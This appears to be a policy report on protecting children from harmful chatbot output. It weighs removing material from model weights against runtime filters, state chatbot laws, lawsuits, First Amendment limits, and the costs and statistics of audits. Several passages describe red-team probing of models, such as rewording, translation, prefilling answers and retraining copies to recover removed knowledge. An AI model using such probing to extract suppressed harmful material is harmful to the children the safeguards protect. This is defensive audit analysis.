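Twelve states now have companion chatbot laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026). New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025. It requires companion operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The Oregon and Washington laws let individuals sue for fixed damages.

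According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), all these state laws require reminders that the user is talking to an AI. Some require a reminder every three hours for all users, and others require one every hour for minors. Operators also need a protocol for recognising suicidal thoughts. A supplier can issue the reminders with a timer, but to recognise suicidal thoughts it needs software that analyses what the user types.

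The laws differ most in which chatbots they cover. According to Eichen's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any publicly available service that mainly simulates human conversation. The homework tutor is more likely to fall under those laws than under California's. In every state the operator is responsible, whichever model it uses, so a supplier can't answer a complaint by blaming the developer's training data.

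McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to shape these definitions in state bills so that some of their main products are exempt. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, objects to much of the legislation. Ambrose argues that content restrictions, age verification and bans did not work for social media, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Some of those harms can be detected only by monitoring, so this argument favours a well-targeted filter over removal.

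### Could a family argue that removal was the safer design?

Families have sued without waiting for these laws. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after a romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in 2024. *SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet from the campaign group Children Now, recounts the claim that the company used addictive design features. It also says the chatbot failed to direct Sewell to help when he told it he was struggling.

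In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's case to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over his death. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that nothing ended the conversations. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. If a company's filter detects danger and the company does nothing, the filter's records can be used in court as evidence that the company knew. A company that relies on removal has no such records, but it also gets no warning of the danger.

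State attorneys general can sue under existing consumer law. Kentucky's suit is based on data privacy and on unfair and deceptive practices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. A deception claim depends on what a company told its customers. A supplier that advertises a model with "all harmful content removed" would take a considerable risk, because a filtered model can still produce a lot of it.

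A family could argue that the company should have removed the material from the model's weights because that was a safer design. In many states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. In California, a plaintiff can also show that the design caused the injury, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court considers whether a safer design was feasible, among other factors.

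Feasibility is the easiest part for the family to prove. Leading developers already filter some hazardous material out of training data, so a company could hardly claim that nobody knew how. The family would still have to show that the failure to remove the material caused the injury. If a chatbot gave a child specialised details of a self-harm method, and the child used them, removal might well have made a difference. But in Garcia's case the alleged harm came from romance and dependence, which no known method can remove from a model.

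The company would also argue that removal has drawbacks, because a model with little information about suicide may fail to recognise a suicidal child, and adults lose the information too. A plaintiff could propose a simpler alternative, such as ending the conversation, alerting a parent or putting the child through to a crisis line. The supplier of a homework tutor has a further defence, because it can't change the model's weights. The family would have to argue that the supplier should have chosen another model, or sue the model's developer.

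No US court appears to have decided whether removal was a safer design that a company should have adopted. Garcia's complaint made a related allegation, that Character.AI had used training data known for toxic conversations and sexual material, but the judge did not rule on whether cleaner data would have made the app safer. The distinction between defects and ideas may count against a claim based on removal, because arguing that a model should never have learned something is closer to complaining about ideas than arguing about a missing age check is.

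### Three Supreme Court cases

The First Amendment limits what government can do about speech. It doesn't stop a private company from filtering its model or training data as heavily as it likes, so the constitutional problem arises only when a law requires the filtering.

Courts usually apply one of two tests. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws pass this test. Intermediate scrutiny is much easier to satisfy, because it requires only an important interest and a law that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

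In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that made it a crime to publish material harmful to minors on the web for commercial purposes. A website could defend itself by showing that it had checked ages, for example with a credit card. By five votes to four, the Court kept the law on hold because the government had not shown that filters on home computers would work less well than the law. The majority accepted that filters miss some harmful material and block some harmless material, but said they could also stop foreign pornography, which the law could hardly reach, and that adults could switch them off. It wrote that filters impose "selective restrictions on speech at the receiving end, not universal restrictions at the source".

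Justice Breyer argued in dissent that filters already existed and children were still seeing pornography, so filtering was the status quo Congress was trying to improve rather than an alternative to the law. The lower courts later blocked the law permanently.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. States can keep sexual material from children even when adults have a right to it, but the majority refused to extend that exception to violence. It wrote that a state has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". The majority applied strict scrutiny and found that California's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and small effects on children.

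In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld a Texas law that makes websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The six justices in the majority applied only intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that the burden on adults was incidental because they could still see everything once they had proved their age. The majority distinguished *Ashcroft*, which it said involved a law that effectively banned speech between adults. The three dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny because the law singles out speech by its content and burdens adults who want to see it.

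### How a removal order would compare with a filtering order

No court has ruled on a law that orders a developer to remove lawful material from a model's weights, so the results in this table are inferred from the three cases.

| A law that orders companies to | Who loses access | Likely test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove lawful pornography from every model's weights | Adults and children | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |
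| Remove it only from models supplied to children | Children | Intermediate scrutiny at most | Constitutional |
| Filter it from minors' accounts, with age checks | Children, and adults who won't prove their age | Intermediate scrutiny | Constitutional |
| Filter violence or upsetting subjects from minors' accounts | Children | Strict scrutiny | Doubtful |
| Delete CSAM from training data | Nobody with a right to it | None of these, since the First Amendment does not protect CSAM | Constitutional |

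The first law is very nearly the universal restriction at the source that worried the Court in *Ashcroft*. *Paxton* would not help the government, because the same weights serve everyone, so a nurse or a novelist could not get the material back by proving their age. The Court addressed the same problem in *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), when it struck down a ban on books unsuitable for young people because the ban left adults with only what was fit for children.

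The government could reply that it was setting a safety standard for a manufactured product, like a limit on lead in paint. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a talking toy. But lead is dangerous regardless of anyone's opinion of it, whereas the state would be ordering the removal of pornography because of what it depicts. It also would not be enough to say that adults can find pornography elsewhere, an argument the Court rejected in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997).

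The government's other reply would be that filters let some unsafe material through. It would then have to show that removal works better, which would be difficult because, in experiments, image generators trained on filtered data still produced unsafe pictures. A challenger would cite that result and point to the alternative of a strict filter on teenagers' accounts, which would not affect adults.

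Limiting the order to children's products would remove most of the problem, but it would be expensive if developers had to train a second model. If knowledge localisation lets a developer hold sexual material in a removable module, as GRAM does with virology, and switch it off for minors, a removal order would burden adults no more than a filtering order does. Both orders would then depend on age assurance, which *Paxton* makes easier to defend for sexual material.

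Government orders to filter outputs raise their own constitutional problem when they cover more than sexual content. The filters in *Ashcroft* were installed by parents who chose to use them, and government could encourage their use, as Congress has done by attaching conditions to school and library funding. But a law that compels a company to block a subject for all minors itself restricts speech. After *Brown*, a state would need strong evidence before ordering a filter against violent stories, and a filter that also blocked anatomy homework would look poorly tailored to its purpose.

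The Constitution appears to allow some, but not all, restrictions on speech about suicide. In 2014 Minnesota's supreme court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld one on assisting it. A law aimed at detailed instructions to a particular child would therefore be more likely to survive a challenge than one covering the whole subject. Requiring companies to show a helpline number restricts less speech than requiring them to block content, though a court could still object to the state dictating what they say.

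The time limits and switched-off notifications in Adam's Law are easier to defend than its ban on flattery, because they apply whatever the chatbot talks about, while the ban depends on the chatbot's words. The risk assessment could also be challenged. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that an earlier California law probably violated the First Amendment by making companies assess and reduce the risk that children would see harmful content online. Adam's Law instead has companies assess defined harms from using a chatbot, and that difference may be enough for the requirement to survive a challenge.

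All of this assumes that a chatbot's answers count as speech. The judge in Garcia's case was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that they do. If the courts decide that they don't, both kinds of order become easier to defend. Adults could still argue that the orders violate their First Amendment right to receive information, and developers could argue that choosing a model's training data is their own editorial decision.

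The government's case for requiring removal is strongest for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights can discard the filter, so a court could not treat filtering as an equally effective alternative. But a removal order would still keep lawful material from adults, and someone with a modest budget could train material as plentiful as pornography back into the model. A judge applying strict scrutiny would ask how many children the order had protected before that happened, which nobody has measured.

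## What does each approach cost to build and to prove to an auditor?

A school that buys a homework tutor needs to know how often it fails, which is the same kind of measurement a judge would want. Auditors will soon ask companion chatbot operators in California the same question. The answer a company can give depends first on whether it controls the model.

### Who can change the weights, and who answers for the product

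Usually only the developer can change a model's weights, and only the developer has full records of the training data. The supplier of the homework tutor has to rely on the developer's account of that data, and developers publish little about how they filter it.

Yet the supplier is responsible for the whole product. The Department for Education expects the company that deals with the school to vouch that the product meets every standard, and California's Adam's Law puts its duties on the operator. A careful supplier will therefore ask for assurances in its contract with the developer. It needs to know which kinds of material the developer filtered out, how many errors the classifier made, and what happened when testers tried to get the finished model to produce the material.

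The supplier also needs notice before the model changes. According to GovBuddy's copy of Adam's Law, an operator must do a new risk assessment before releasing any update that materially changes how the chatbot works or performs. If the developer replaces its model every few months, the supplier may have to repeat the assessment each time. However, the law lets one assessment cover several comparable chatbots, and it accepts an assessment made for another law if its scope and effect are similar.

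Open-weight models are easier to audit, though harder to protect. A supplier that starts from one can do more of the checking itself, including retraining a copy to see whether the removed material comes back. A supplier that reaches the model over the internet can usually only ask it questions.

### What each approach costs

| Expense | Who pays first | When | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the training data | Developer | Once for each model | 0.83% of training compute for the main classifier in one pipeline |
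| Correcting a mistake in the screening | Developer | After each serious mistake | Up to a whole new training run |
| A separate children's model | Developer | With every new generation | A second training run |
| One model with removable modules | Developer | Once for each model | About one training run |
| A runtime filter | Supplier | With every message | Little computing, but possibly a lot of staff time |

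The 0.83% figure comes from *Deep Ignorance*. EleutherAI reports that the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost under $9,000 at $3 per chip per hour.

Filtering training data for a children's product would probably take more compute than EleutherAI's filtering did. EleutherAI's search for blocked terms cleared about 92% of the documents, so the classifier had to process only the remaining 8%. This works for virology because it has its own vocabulary, but instructions for self-harm mostly use household words, so a list of terms would clear far fewer documents. If EleutherAI's classifier had processed every document, its share of the training compute would have been about 10%. That share falls as models grow, because the classifier's compute depends only on the amount of text, while training compute also depends on the number of weights. For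 a model ten times larger trained on the same text, classifying every document would take about 1%, which is close to EleutherAI's actual share.

Labelling documents takes human work as well as computing power. EleutherAI trained its classifier on 198,184 documents, some labelled by experts and some by a language model. People would need about 3,300 hours to label that many at a minute each, and a children's product has to cover several kinds of harm. Filtering also leaves the developer with less training text. EleutherAI chose to remove too much rather than too little, and its stronger filter dropped 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. It made up the difference by training on some of the remaining text twice.

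Mistakes are the most expensive part of data filtering. Suppose a developer learns after release that its classifier missed a large forum on extreme dieting. To remove the forum from the training data, it has to train the model again. At EleutherAI's ratio, that costs about 120 times as much as running the classifier, which is hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. The developer will more likely try unlearning, which is cheap but mainly suppresses knowledge, or leave the problem to its customers' filters. A supplier that finds the same gap in a runtime filter can retrain a small classifier or edit a written policy, perhaps within days.

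A company that keeps a separate children's model must pay for a second training run with every generation and spread that cost over fewer customers. Anthropic calls the cost of separate filtered versions prohibitive for the largest models. GRAM's removable modules would avoid most of that cost, but no product is known to use them.

A filter costs more the more children use it. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for every token it reads. Suppose the guard model has a billion weights and each exchange, with some of the earlier conversation, comes to 1,000 tokens. One check then takes

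2 × 10⁹ × 1,000 = 2 × 10¹² operations

A chip that performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second can check 100 exchanges a second, so checking a million exchanges a day takes just under three hours and, at $3 an hour, costs less than $10. Children use a tutor mostly after school, so the supplier has to pay for enough chips to handle that peak, which would make the real cost higher but still small. In a talking toy that runs a billion-weight model on its own chip, however, a guard of the same size would roughly double the computation.

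Reviewing the blocks costs far more. An ordinary filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages might block 10,940 of a million messages a day. At a minute each, reviewing them would take 182 hours, or a full day's work for 23 people. Suppose a better filter caught just as many harmful messages but wrongly blocked only 0.05% of the harmless ones, about the rate at which Anthropic's weapons filter flagged requests. It would block about 1,450 messages, which three people could review in a day. Most of the cost of reviewing an ordinary filter's blocks therefore comes from its mistakes, so a supplier can justify paying a good deal for a better filter.

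Filtering by age adds the cost of age assurance. California's proposed regulations would not accept a typed date of birth as proof of age but would allow facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic methods, according to Eichen and Leong. They expect largely the same techniques to satisfy Colorado's requirements, so a company could build one system for both states. The homework tutor can avoid this expense by treating every user as a child.

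The operator of a general chatbot can spend less by excluding children. Eichen and Leong explain that an operator that identifies and excludes minors only has to meet the age assurance rule and publish a description of how it does so. Some companies will probably choose this over making the product safe for children.

### Models trained only on text for children

A developer could avoid most of the screening by training only on text chosen for children, such as textbooks, storybooks and simple encyclopedias, but there isn't enough of it. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, limits models to at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by the early teens. Its text includes children's books and transcripts of adults talking to children. EleutherAI trained its models on more than 4,000 times as much text and did not intend them to compete with the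 leading models of their size.

BabyLM was set up to study how language is learned, not to make safe products. Its models can learn a good deal of grammar from a small amount of text, but they are unlikely to learn a school's history or science curriculum from it.

A developer could also have an existing model write the training text. In *TinyStories* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft used OpenAI's models to generate short stories in words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million weights learned from these to write fluent stories several paragraphs long. Such a model could suit a bedtime toy and would fit on a cheap chip, but it couldn't explain fractions.

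The same group then trained phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights, mostly on textbook-like text that another model had written. It did as well as models five times its size on several tests of reasoning and language. The researchers found that it produced less toxic output, which they credited to the absence of web text, but it still produced some. They also warned that it made things up. This is the most encouraging result for building a model specifically for children, though nobody tested phi-1.5 on children's questions.

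Some models described as made for children began as general-purpose models. KidLM, from the University of Alberta, is an existing language model trained further on text written for children. The extra training changes how the model writes, but there is no reason to think it removes what the original learned. A supplier that sees "built for children" in a sales brochure should ask whether the developer trained the weights from scratch.

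Besides losing some coverage of school subjects, a model trained only on text suitable for children will cover less slang, fewer languages and less about the things that frighten children, so it may be worse at spotting a child in trouble. Nobody appears to have published a conversational model trained only on curated children's text at close to commercial size, so the loss is hard to estimate.

### What a developer has to show about removal

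An auditor can start with the developer's records, which should include the sources of the training data, the definition of the unwanted material, the classifier's version and threshold, how much it removed, and samples of what it removed and kept. Good records prove that the developer filtered its data, but not that the filter worked.

For that, the auditor needs the classifier's error rates on real documents that people have labelled by hand, and has to turn the percentages into quantities. Suppose that 100 million training images show children and the filter finds 94% of them, about the best rate in the image-generator experiments:

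100,000,000 × (1 − 0.94) = 6,000,000

Six million pictures remain after the first filter. A second filter that was equally good and made its mistakes independently would cut this to 360,000. In practice, both filters would tend to miss the same pictures, such as drawings or ones where a child is half hidden behind furniture.

The auditor then tries to draw the knowledge out of the model by asking direct questions, rewording them, translating them into other languages, and supplying the first half of an answer for the model to finish.

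The auditor should also retrain a copy of the model on a small amount of the unwanted material and measure how fast the ability returns. This test is useful even if no child could reach the weights, because a quick recovery suggests that the developer only suppressed the knowledge. Retraining a second copy on the supplier's own harmless data would show whether ordinary fine-tuning brings any of the knowledge back. Retraining on instructions for self-harm produces a dangerous model, so the auditor has to keep that copy secure and delete it afterwards.

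The best evidence that filtering the training data worked is a comparison with a model trained the same way on unfiltered data. Without that comparison, a low score on dangerous questions might just mean that the model is bad at answering questions in general. The comparison requires another training run, so developers of very large models will probably compare pairs of small models and assume that the result holds at full size.

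EleutherAI released its filtered and unfiltered models, its training data and its filtering code, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the work. A commercial developer is unlikely to publish as much, but it could let an auditor examine the same kinds of material in private.

### What a supplier has to show about a filter

A filter's main record is its log. A useful entry gives the filter version, the score, the threshold, what the child saw and whether an adult received an alert. An auditor can review a few hundred blocked messages and count how many were harmless.

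Harmful messages that the filter missed are much harder to find. In the example with a million messages a day, the filter allowed 989,060 messages, 50 of them harmful. A random sample of 1,000 allowed messages would contain none of the harmful ones about 95% of the time. The auditor can improve the odds of finding one by taking more of the sample from messages that scored just under the threshold, and can also send known harmful messages through the live system from test accounts.

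The supplier should report error rates separately for each age group and language, because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose 2% of harmful messages are in Urdu, and the filter misses half of those but only 5% of the rest. Its overall miss rate would be 5.9%, only slightly higher than the rate for the other languages.

All these figures describe one version of the product. A new guard, a new model or a rewritten system prompt can change them, so the supplier has to test again after each update. Removal has an advantage because tests of what the weights contain stay valid as long as the weights stay the same, though a change to the system prompt or the search tool can still alter what the child sees.

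### How many tests are enough

Suppose an auditor runs n tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of a perfect run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the auditor needs this probability to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, an auditor needs 29,956 tests with no failures. If one test fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000, and if two fail, to about 63,000.

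A product that meets this standard and handles a million messages a day could still fail up to 100 times a day. Proving that it fails less than once a day would take about three million tests in a row without a failure.

The auditor also has to decide which messages to test the filter on. The filter that misses 50 harmful messages in a million lets one through for every 20,000 messages of all kinds. A supplier could truthfully advertise that rate, which meets a standard of one in 10,000, even though the filter misses one in 20 harmful messages. To check the share of harmful messages it misses, the auditor has to test it on harmful messages only. The filter must catch all 59 messages in a test to show that it misses fewer than 5%, or all 299 to show that it misses fewer than 1%.

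The formula works only if the tests are independent. Thirty thousand tests made by rewording 100 questions 300 times each are worth far fewer, because a model that handles one wording well will probably handle the next. A common correction is

effective number of tests = n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where k is the number of wordings per question and ρ measures how strongly they succeed or fail together, from 0 to 1. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the 30,000 tests are worth about 970. A perfect score would then support a claim of fewer than one failure in about 320.

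The tests also have to resemble what children send. Questions written to trick a model are good for finding faults, but they don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use. Children's real messages can be used to measure that rate, but using them raises privacy concerns.

Grading the answers adds to the cost. A person who spends a minute on each answer needs 500 hours to grade 30,000. If the auditor wants the same assurance for each of three age groups in each of four languages, the total is 360,000 answers and 6,000 hours. A language model can grade them cheaply, but it makes mistakes too. If it misses half of the failures, the auditor needs twice as many tests.

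The same arithmetic applies to training data, but the collections are so large that even a low rate of harmful documents can mean many of them. Suppose 500 million documents remain after filtering, and the auditor reads 3,000 at random and finds nothing harmful. Up to one in 1,000 could still be harmful, which is 500,000 documents. To show that fewer than 1,000 remain, the auditor would have to read 1.5 million and again find nothing harmful.

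An auditor can estimate how often a filter fails in a given kind of use by testing enough examples. A claim that material is absent from a model's weights is harder to verify because it covers every question anyone could ask. A single accurate answer would disprove the claim, but testing can't prove it, because an untried wording might work. Clean training data doesn't prove it either, since a model can infer some things from harmless text.

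Both approaches therefore need tests of what the product says. Even a developer with perfect records has to try hard to make the model produce the removed material. But a supplier rarely has to prove that the material is completely absent. For the homework tutor, the supplier only needs to show that children very seldom get harmful answers. An auditor can measure that the same way whether the developer removed the material or the supplier filters the outputs.

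### When the test itself may be a crime

An auditor who tests an image generator by asking it for CSAM has made an illegal image if the generator complies. In the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025, the Home Office wrote that companies that wanted to test for such images were either barred by law or faced serious legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed. In the House of Lords that month, a speaker warned that testers could face prosecution, according to Parallel Parliament.

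The law has also limited testing by the people best qualified to do it. In May 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) told the government about a website of chatbot characters where its analysts had acted on 17 reports of AI-generated abuse images in two months. The analysts could remove the images, but the charity's legal remit did not allow them to test whether the chatbots had produced them.

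Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, lets the secretary of state make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Testers could then check whether somebody has built or adapted a tool to make illegal images, and whether an ordinary tool, such as the model behind a children's story illustrator, can be used to make them. The defence can also extend to extreme pornography and sexual deepfakes of adults.

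Ministers can attach conditions to each authorisation, make breaking them an offence punishable by a fine, and withdraw the authorisation. They can also charge fees to recover the government's costs. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, so a charity may have to pay for permission to test.

No regulations under section 111 appear to exist yet, and Parliament would have to approve them. Until then, a tester has no new protection and can still commit the older offence of making an illegal picture by producing one. The Act's offence of possessing an image generator made for abuse material had also not come into force when the official text was updated in August.

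The US has no equivalent scheme. Federal law makes it a crime to produce or possess CSAM and contains no general exception for safety testing. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a proposal from Stanford researchers for a safe harbour, which would let companies test their models rigorously without fear of prosecution. Congress does not appear to have created one, so a company that runs such tests depends on prosecutors choosing not to charge it.

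Auditors in both countries can use indirect evidence. Approved organisations can compare training images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, so nobody has to look at the pictures. An auditor can also test whether a generator draws adult nudity, and whether it can combine a child with something harmless, as in the experiment with glasses. A generator that can't draw nudity at all is much less likely to produce CSAM. The maker of an illustration tool for children therefore has a practical reason to choose a model trained without adult sexual content, because an auditor can lawfully test whether it draws adult nudity.

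### Logs full of children's conversations

An auditor has to read what children typed to check a filter properly. The messages most worth reading are the most private, such as those about self-harm, sexuality or violence at home. Removing names helps, but a girl who mentions her uncle, her school and her swimming club may still be easy to identify.

The supplier can let the auditor read a small sample of real conversations on the supplier's computers, without copying anything, and report only totals. It can use invented conversations for most of the tests and real ones only to check that the invented ones are realistic. The reviewers need training because they may come across a child who is currently in danger, and the supplier has to decide in advance who will respond.

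Privacy law also limits how many conversations are left for an auditor to read. If a supplier deletes most conversations after 30 days, an auditor who comes every two years can read little beyond the last month's. The supplier could keep its monthly error rates for longer, but the auditor would have to trust them, because nobody can recalculate them once the conversations are deleted.

According to the text on GovBuddy, the three-year storage rule in Adam's Law applies only to deaths, serious self-harm, and cases where an operator has warned a parent of an imminent threat, and the operator may not delete the child's account while it has to keep the records. These records will help an investigator reconstruct what went wrong, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they come only from cases that somebody noticed.

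A developer that relies on removal can hand over its test results without showing anyone a child's messages, which makes its evidence easier to share. However, an auditor can learn little from those results about the children who use the product.

### Audit schemes, and who pays for them

Adam's Law has the most developed audit scheme for children's AI, and the first audits are due by 2029. The law defines the audit as an independent assessment of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" an operator needs to comply, so it mainly covers how the company works. An auditor could reasonably decide to test thousands of answers, but the definition doesn't require it.

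The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, according to the official digest on CalMatters. California's attorney general can obtain a report for cause, and it then stays confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have required the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits, which the California Senate Appropriations Committee expected to cost the state a great deal each year (*SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). The digest of the final law no longer mentions that annual report. A parent choosing a chatbot in 2029 will therefore probably not be able to read the audit.

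Operators will presumably pay for their own audits, as companies do for audits of their accounts. Auditors who depend on their customers for income have a reason to be lenient, though the threat of a perjury charge partly offsets it. The largest companies will bear the cost first. Most makers of homework tutors will have no audit to show a school until 2032 unless they volunteer for one.

*CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026), sent on behalf of California's chamber of commerce and its allies, objected to the whole idea of audits. It argued that there were too few competent AI auditors, that audits could expose sensitive business information, and that outside audits generally do not improve safety. The first objection is fair, since few firms have experience testing chatbots with children in mind. Keeping audit reports confidential partly addresses the second. The Kumma toy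 bear is evidence against the third, because its maker improved it considerably after outsiders tested it and published their findings, though the publicity may have done more than the testing.

California has since tried to create a market for AI audits. In 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors, as the journalist Ramos reports. Neither is specific to children. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require independent audits of some AI systems, but it is still a bill.

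The UK Department for Education's standards do not appear to come with an official certificate, so each school has to judge the supplier's evidence itself. A small primary school is unlikely to have anyone who can tell 30,000 independent tests from 100 questions reworded 300 times. The government or a group of schools could pay for one set of tests and share the results, which would cost much less than every school repeating them.

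Existing certificates for children's services mostly concern privacy. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has approved a scheme for age-appropriate design, and in the US the FTC approves private programmes that certify compliance with COPPA. Companies pay for certification under both. If a talking toy carries a badge from one of these schemes, that is some evidence of how its maker handles recordings, but it doesn't show how the toy answers a child's dangerous questions, such as where to find knives.

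## What do film ratings, television rules and internet filters show?

A film's age rating, unlike a privacy badge on a toy, depends on what a child would see and hear. Film boards, broadcasters and schools have long faced much the same choice as AI companies. They can alter a work, as a developer does by removing material from a model's weights, or leave it intact and control who can reach it, as a runtime filter does. They have tried both, and researchers have measured some of the results.

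### Cutting a film before its release

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) has rated cinema films for more than a century, but at first it had no power over home video. According to the BBFC's *The Video Recordings Act*, no law controlled what distributors could put on tape after video recorders reached the UK in 1978, so small companies sold horror and pornography, including films that the board had refused to pass for cinemas. Prosecutors could use obscenity law only once a tape was on sale, when many copies were already in people's homes. Courts could also disagree about whether the same title was obscene.

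The Video Recordings Act 1984 requires distributors to submit each video to the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) before release. The BBFC can give the video an age rating, demand cuts first, or reject it. The Act also controls access by making it an offence for a shop to sell a 15-rated video to a 12-year-old. Open-weight models raise the same problem that Parliament faced with videos, because nobody can recall the copies once they are released.

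Educational videos were among those exempt from rating. In 2014 ministers narrowed this exemption, so an educational video that shows self-harm, for example, may now need a rating. The government's plan to exempt dedicated educational platforms from its new online rules for children could similarly let through unsuitable material.

Distributors often choose to cut a film to get a lower rating. In 2022 Paramount took one mild swear word out of a cartoon, *Tad the Lost Explorer and the Curse of the Mummy*, and the rating dropped from PG to U, according to Film Stories' *The annual BBFC report*. The distributor of *RRR*, an Indian action film, wanted a 12A but got a 15, because the film had so much violence that cutting it was not viable. For AI developers, a drug recipe is a little like the swear word, which could be cut on its own, while flattery and romance are more like the violence in *RRR*,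 which was too extensive to cut.

The board also makes compulsory cuts. It required one in a 2026 release on HBO Max because a shot constituted an indecent image of a child, according to an explanation quoted by Melon Farmers, a hobby site that tracks censorship. In 2022 the BBFC cut 11% of the pornographic films it received, mainly to remove abusive or harmful activity, and did not refuse any film. It therefore reserves compulsory cuts for material that no audience should see and leaves most lawful adult material to age ratings. An AI company could divide its work the same way, removing CSAM from the training data for everyone and using age assurance and a filter for ordinary pornography.

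Cuts to a film are also easy to reverse. The BBFC refused *House on the Edge of the Park* in 1981, passed it with about 12 minutes cut in 2001, and passed it uncut for adults in 2022, after its research suggested that the public would no longer consider the film a risk to society. The distributor could restore the scenes because they still existed. To restore material that was filtered out of a finished model's training data, a developer has to train the model further.

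### Selling an edited copy or skipping scenes at home

The US dispute over film editing was about who had the right to alter a film. From June 2000 a Utah company, CleanFlicks, bought films, copied them to a computer, deleted sex, nudity, swearing and gory violence, and sold the edited copies. It bought one original for every copy it sold. Hollywood studios and directors, including Steven Soderbergh, fought it in court.

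In *Clean Flicks of Colorado, LLC v. Steven Soderbergh* (2006), the US District Court for the District of Colorado ruled that making and selling these copies infringed the studios' copyright. CleanFlicks argued that it was criticising the films' content and giving families something they could watch together. Judge Richard Matsch answered that the court could not weigh the social value of the editing, and that deleting scenes added nothing new to a film. CleanFlicks also argued that the studios lost no money, since its customers would not have bought the originals. Matsch replied that copyright owners are entitled to choose their audience. The studios made edited versions for airlines and television but didn't sell them to families.

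Other companies in the case sold technology that edited a film as it played and left the disc unchanged. They dropped out because the US Congress had passed the *Family Entertainment and Copyright Act of 2005*, which includes the Family Movie Act. The Family Movie Act lets a household skip or mute limited parts of a film at home, and lets companies supply the technology, if it plays an authorised copy and creates no fixed copy of the altered version. The technology may not replace what it hides with other sound or pictures. To be safe from trademark claims, its maker must also ensure that viewers see a notice at the start that the film differs from what the director intended.

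The difference between the two methods turned out to be small. VidAngel, a streaming service, bought discs, broke their encryption and tagged each film for 80 kinds of content. Customers chose what to filter out, and the software skipped it during the stream, so no complete edited copy existed, according to the US Copyright Office's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. VidAngel, Inc* (2017). The Ninth Circuit still upheld an order that stopped the service, because VidAngel streamed from copies it had made without permission. The Family Movie Act did not protect it, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. VidAngel, Inc* (2017).

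None of these rulings depended on which method protected children better. The legal result doesn't carry over to AI, since an open-weight model's licence usually allows changes and a supplier's contract normally lets it add a filter. In practice, though, the supplier of a homework tutor depends on what its model's developer chooses to offer, much as viewers depended on the studios, which could have sold family versions of their films but chose not to.

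### The watershed and the V-chip

Between 5.30am and 9pm, British broadcasters may not show material that is unsuitable for children. This rule, called the watershed, restricts access by time of day. It requires no equipment or proof of age, and parents only have to know the time. Broadcasters can combine it with removing material by showing an edited version of a film in the afternoon and the full version at night. The watershed's effect is hard to measure because it covers every home with a television, so researchers have no comparison group. It also doesn't stop children from streaming a programme at any hour.

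The US tried the V-chip, a device that relies on parents to set a ratings limit. It reads the rating that the broadcaster sends with each programme and blocks any programme above that limit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The V-Chip and TV Ratings*, every new television with a screen of 13 inches or more had to contain a V-chip from January 2000, but using it was optional.

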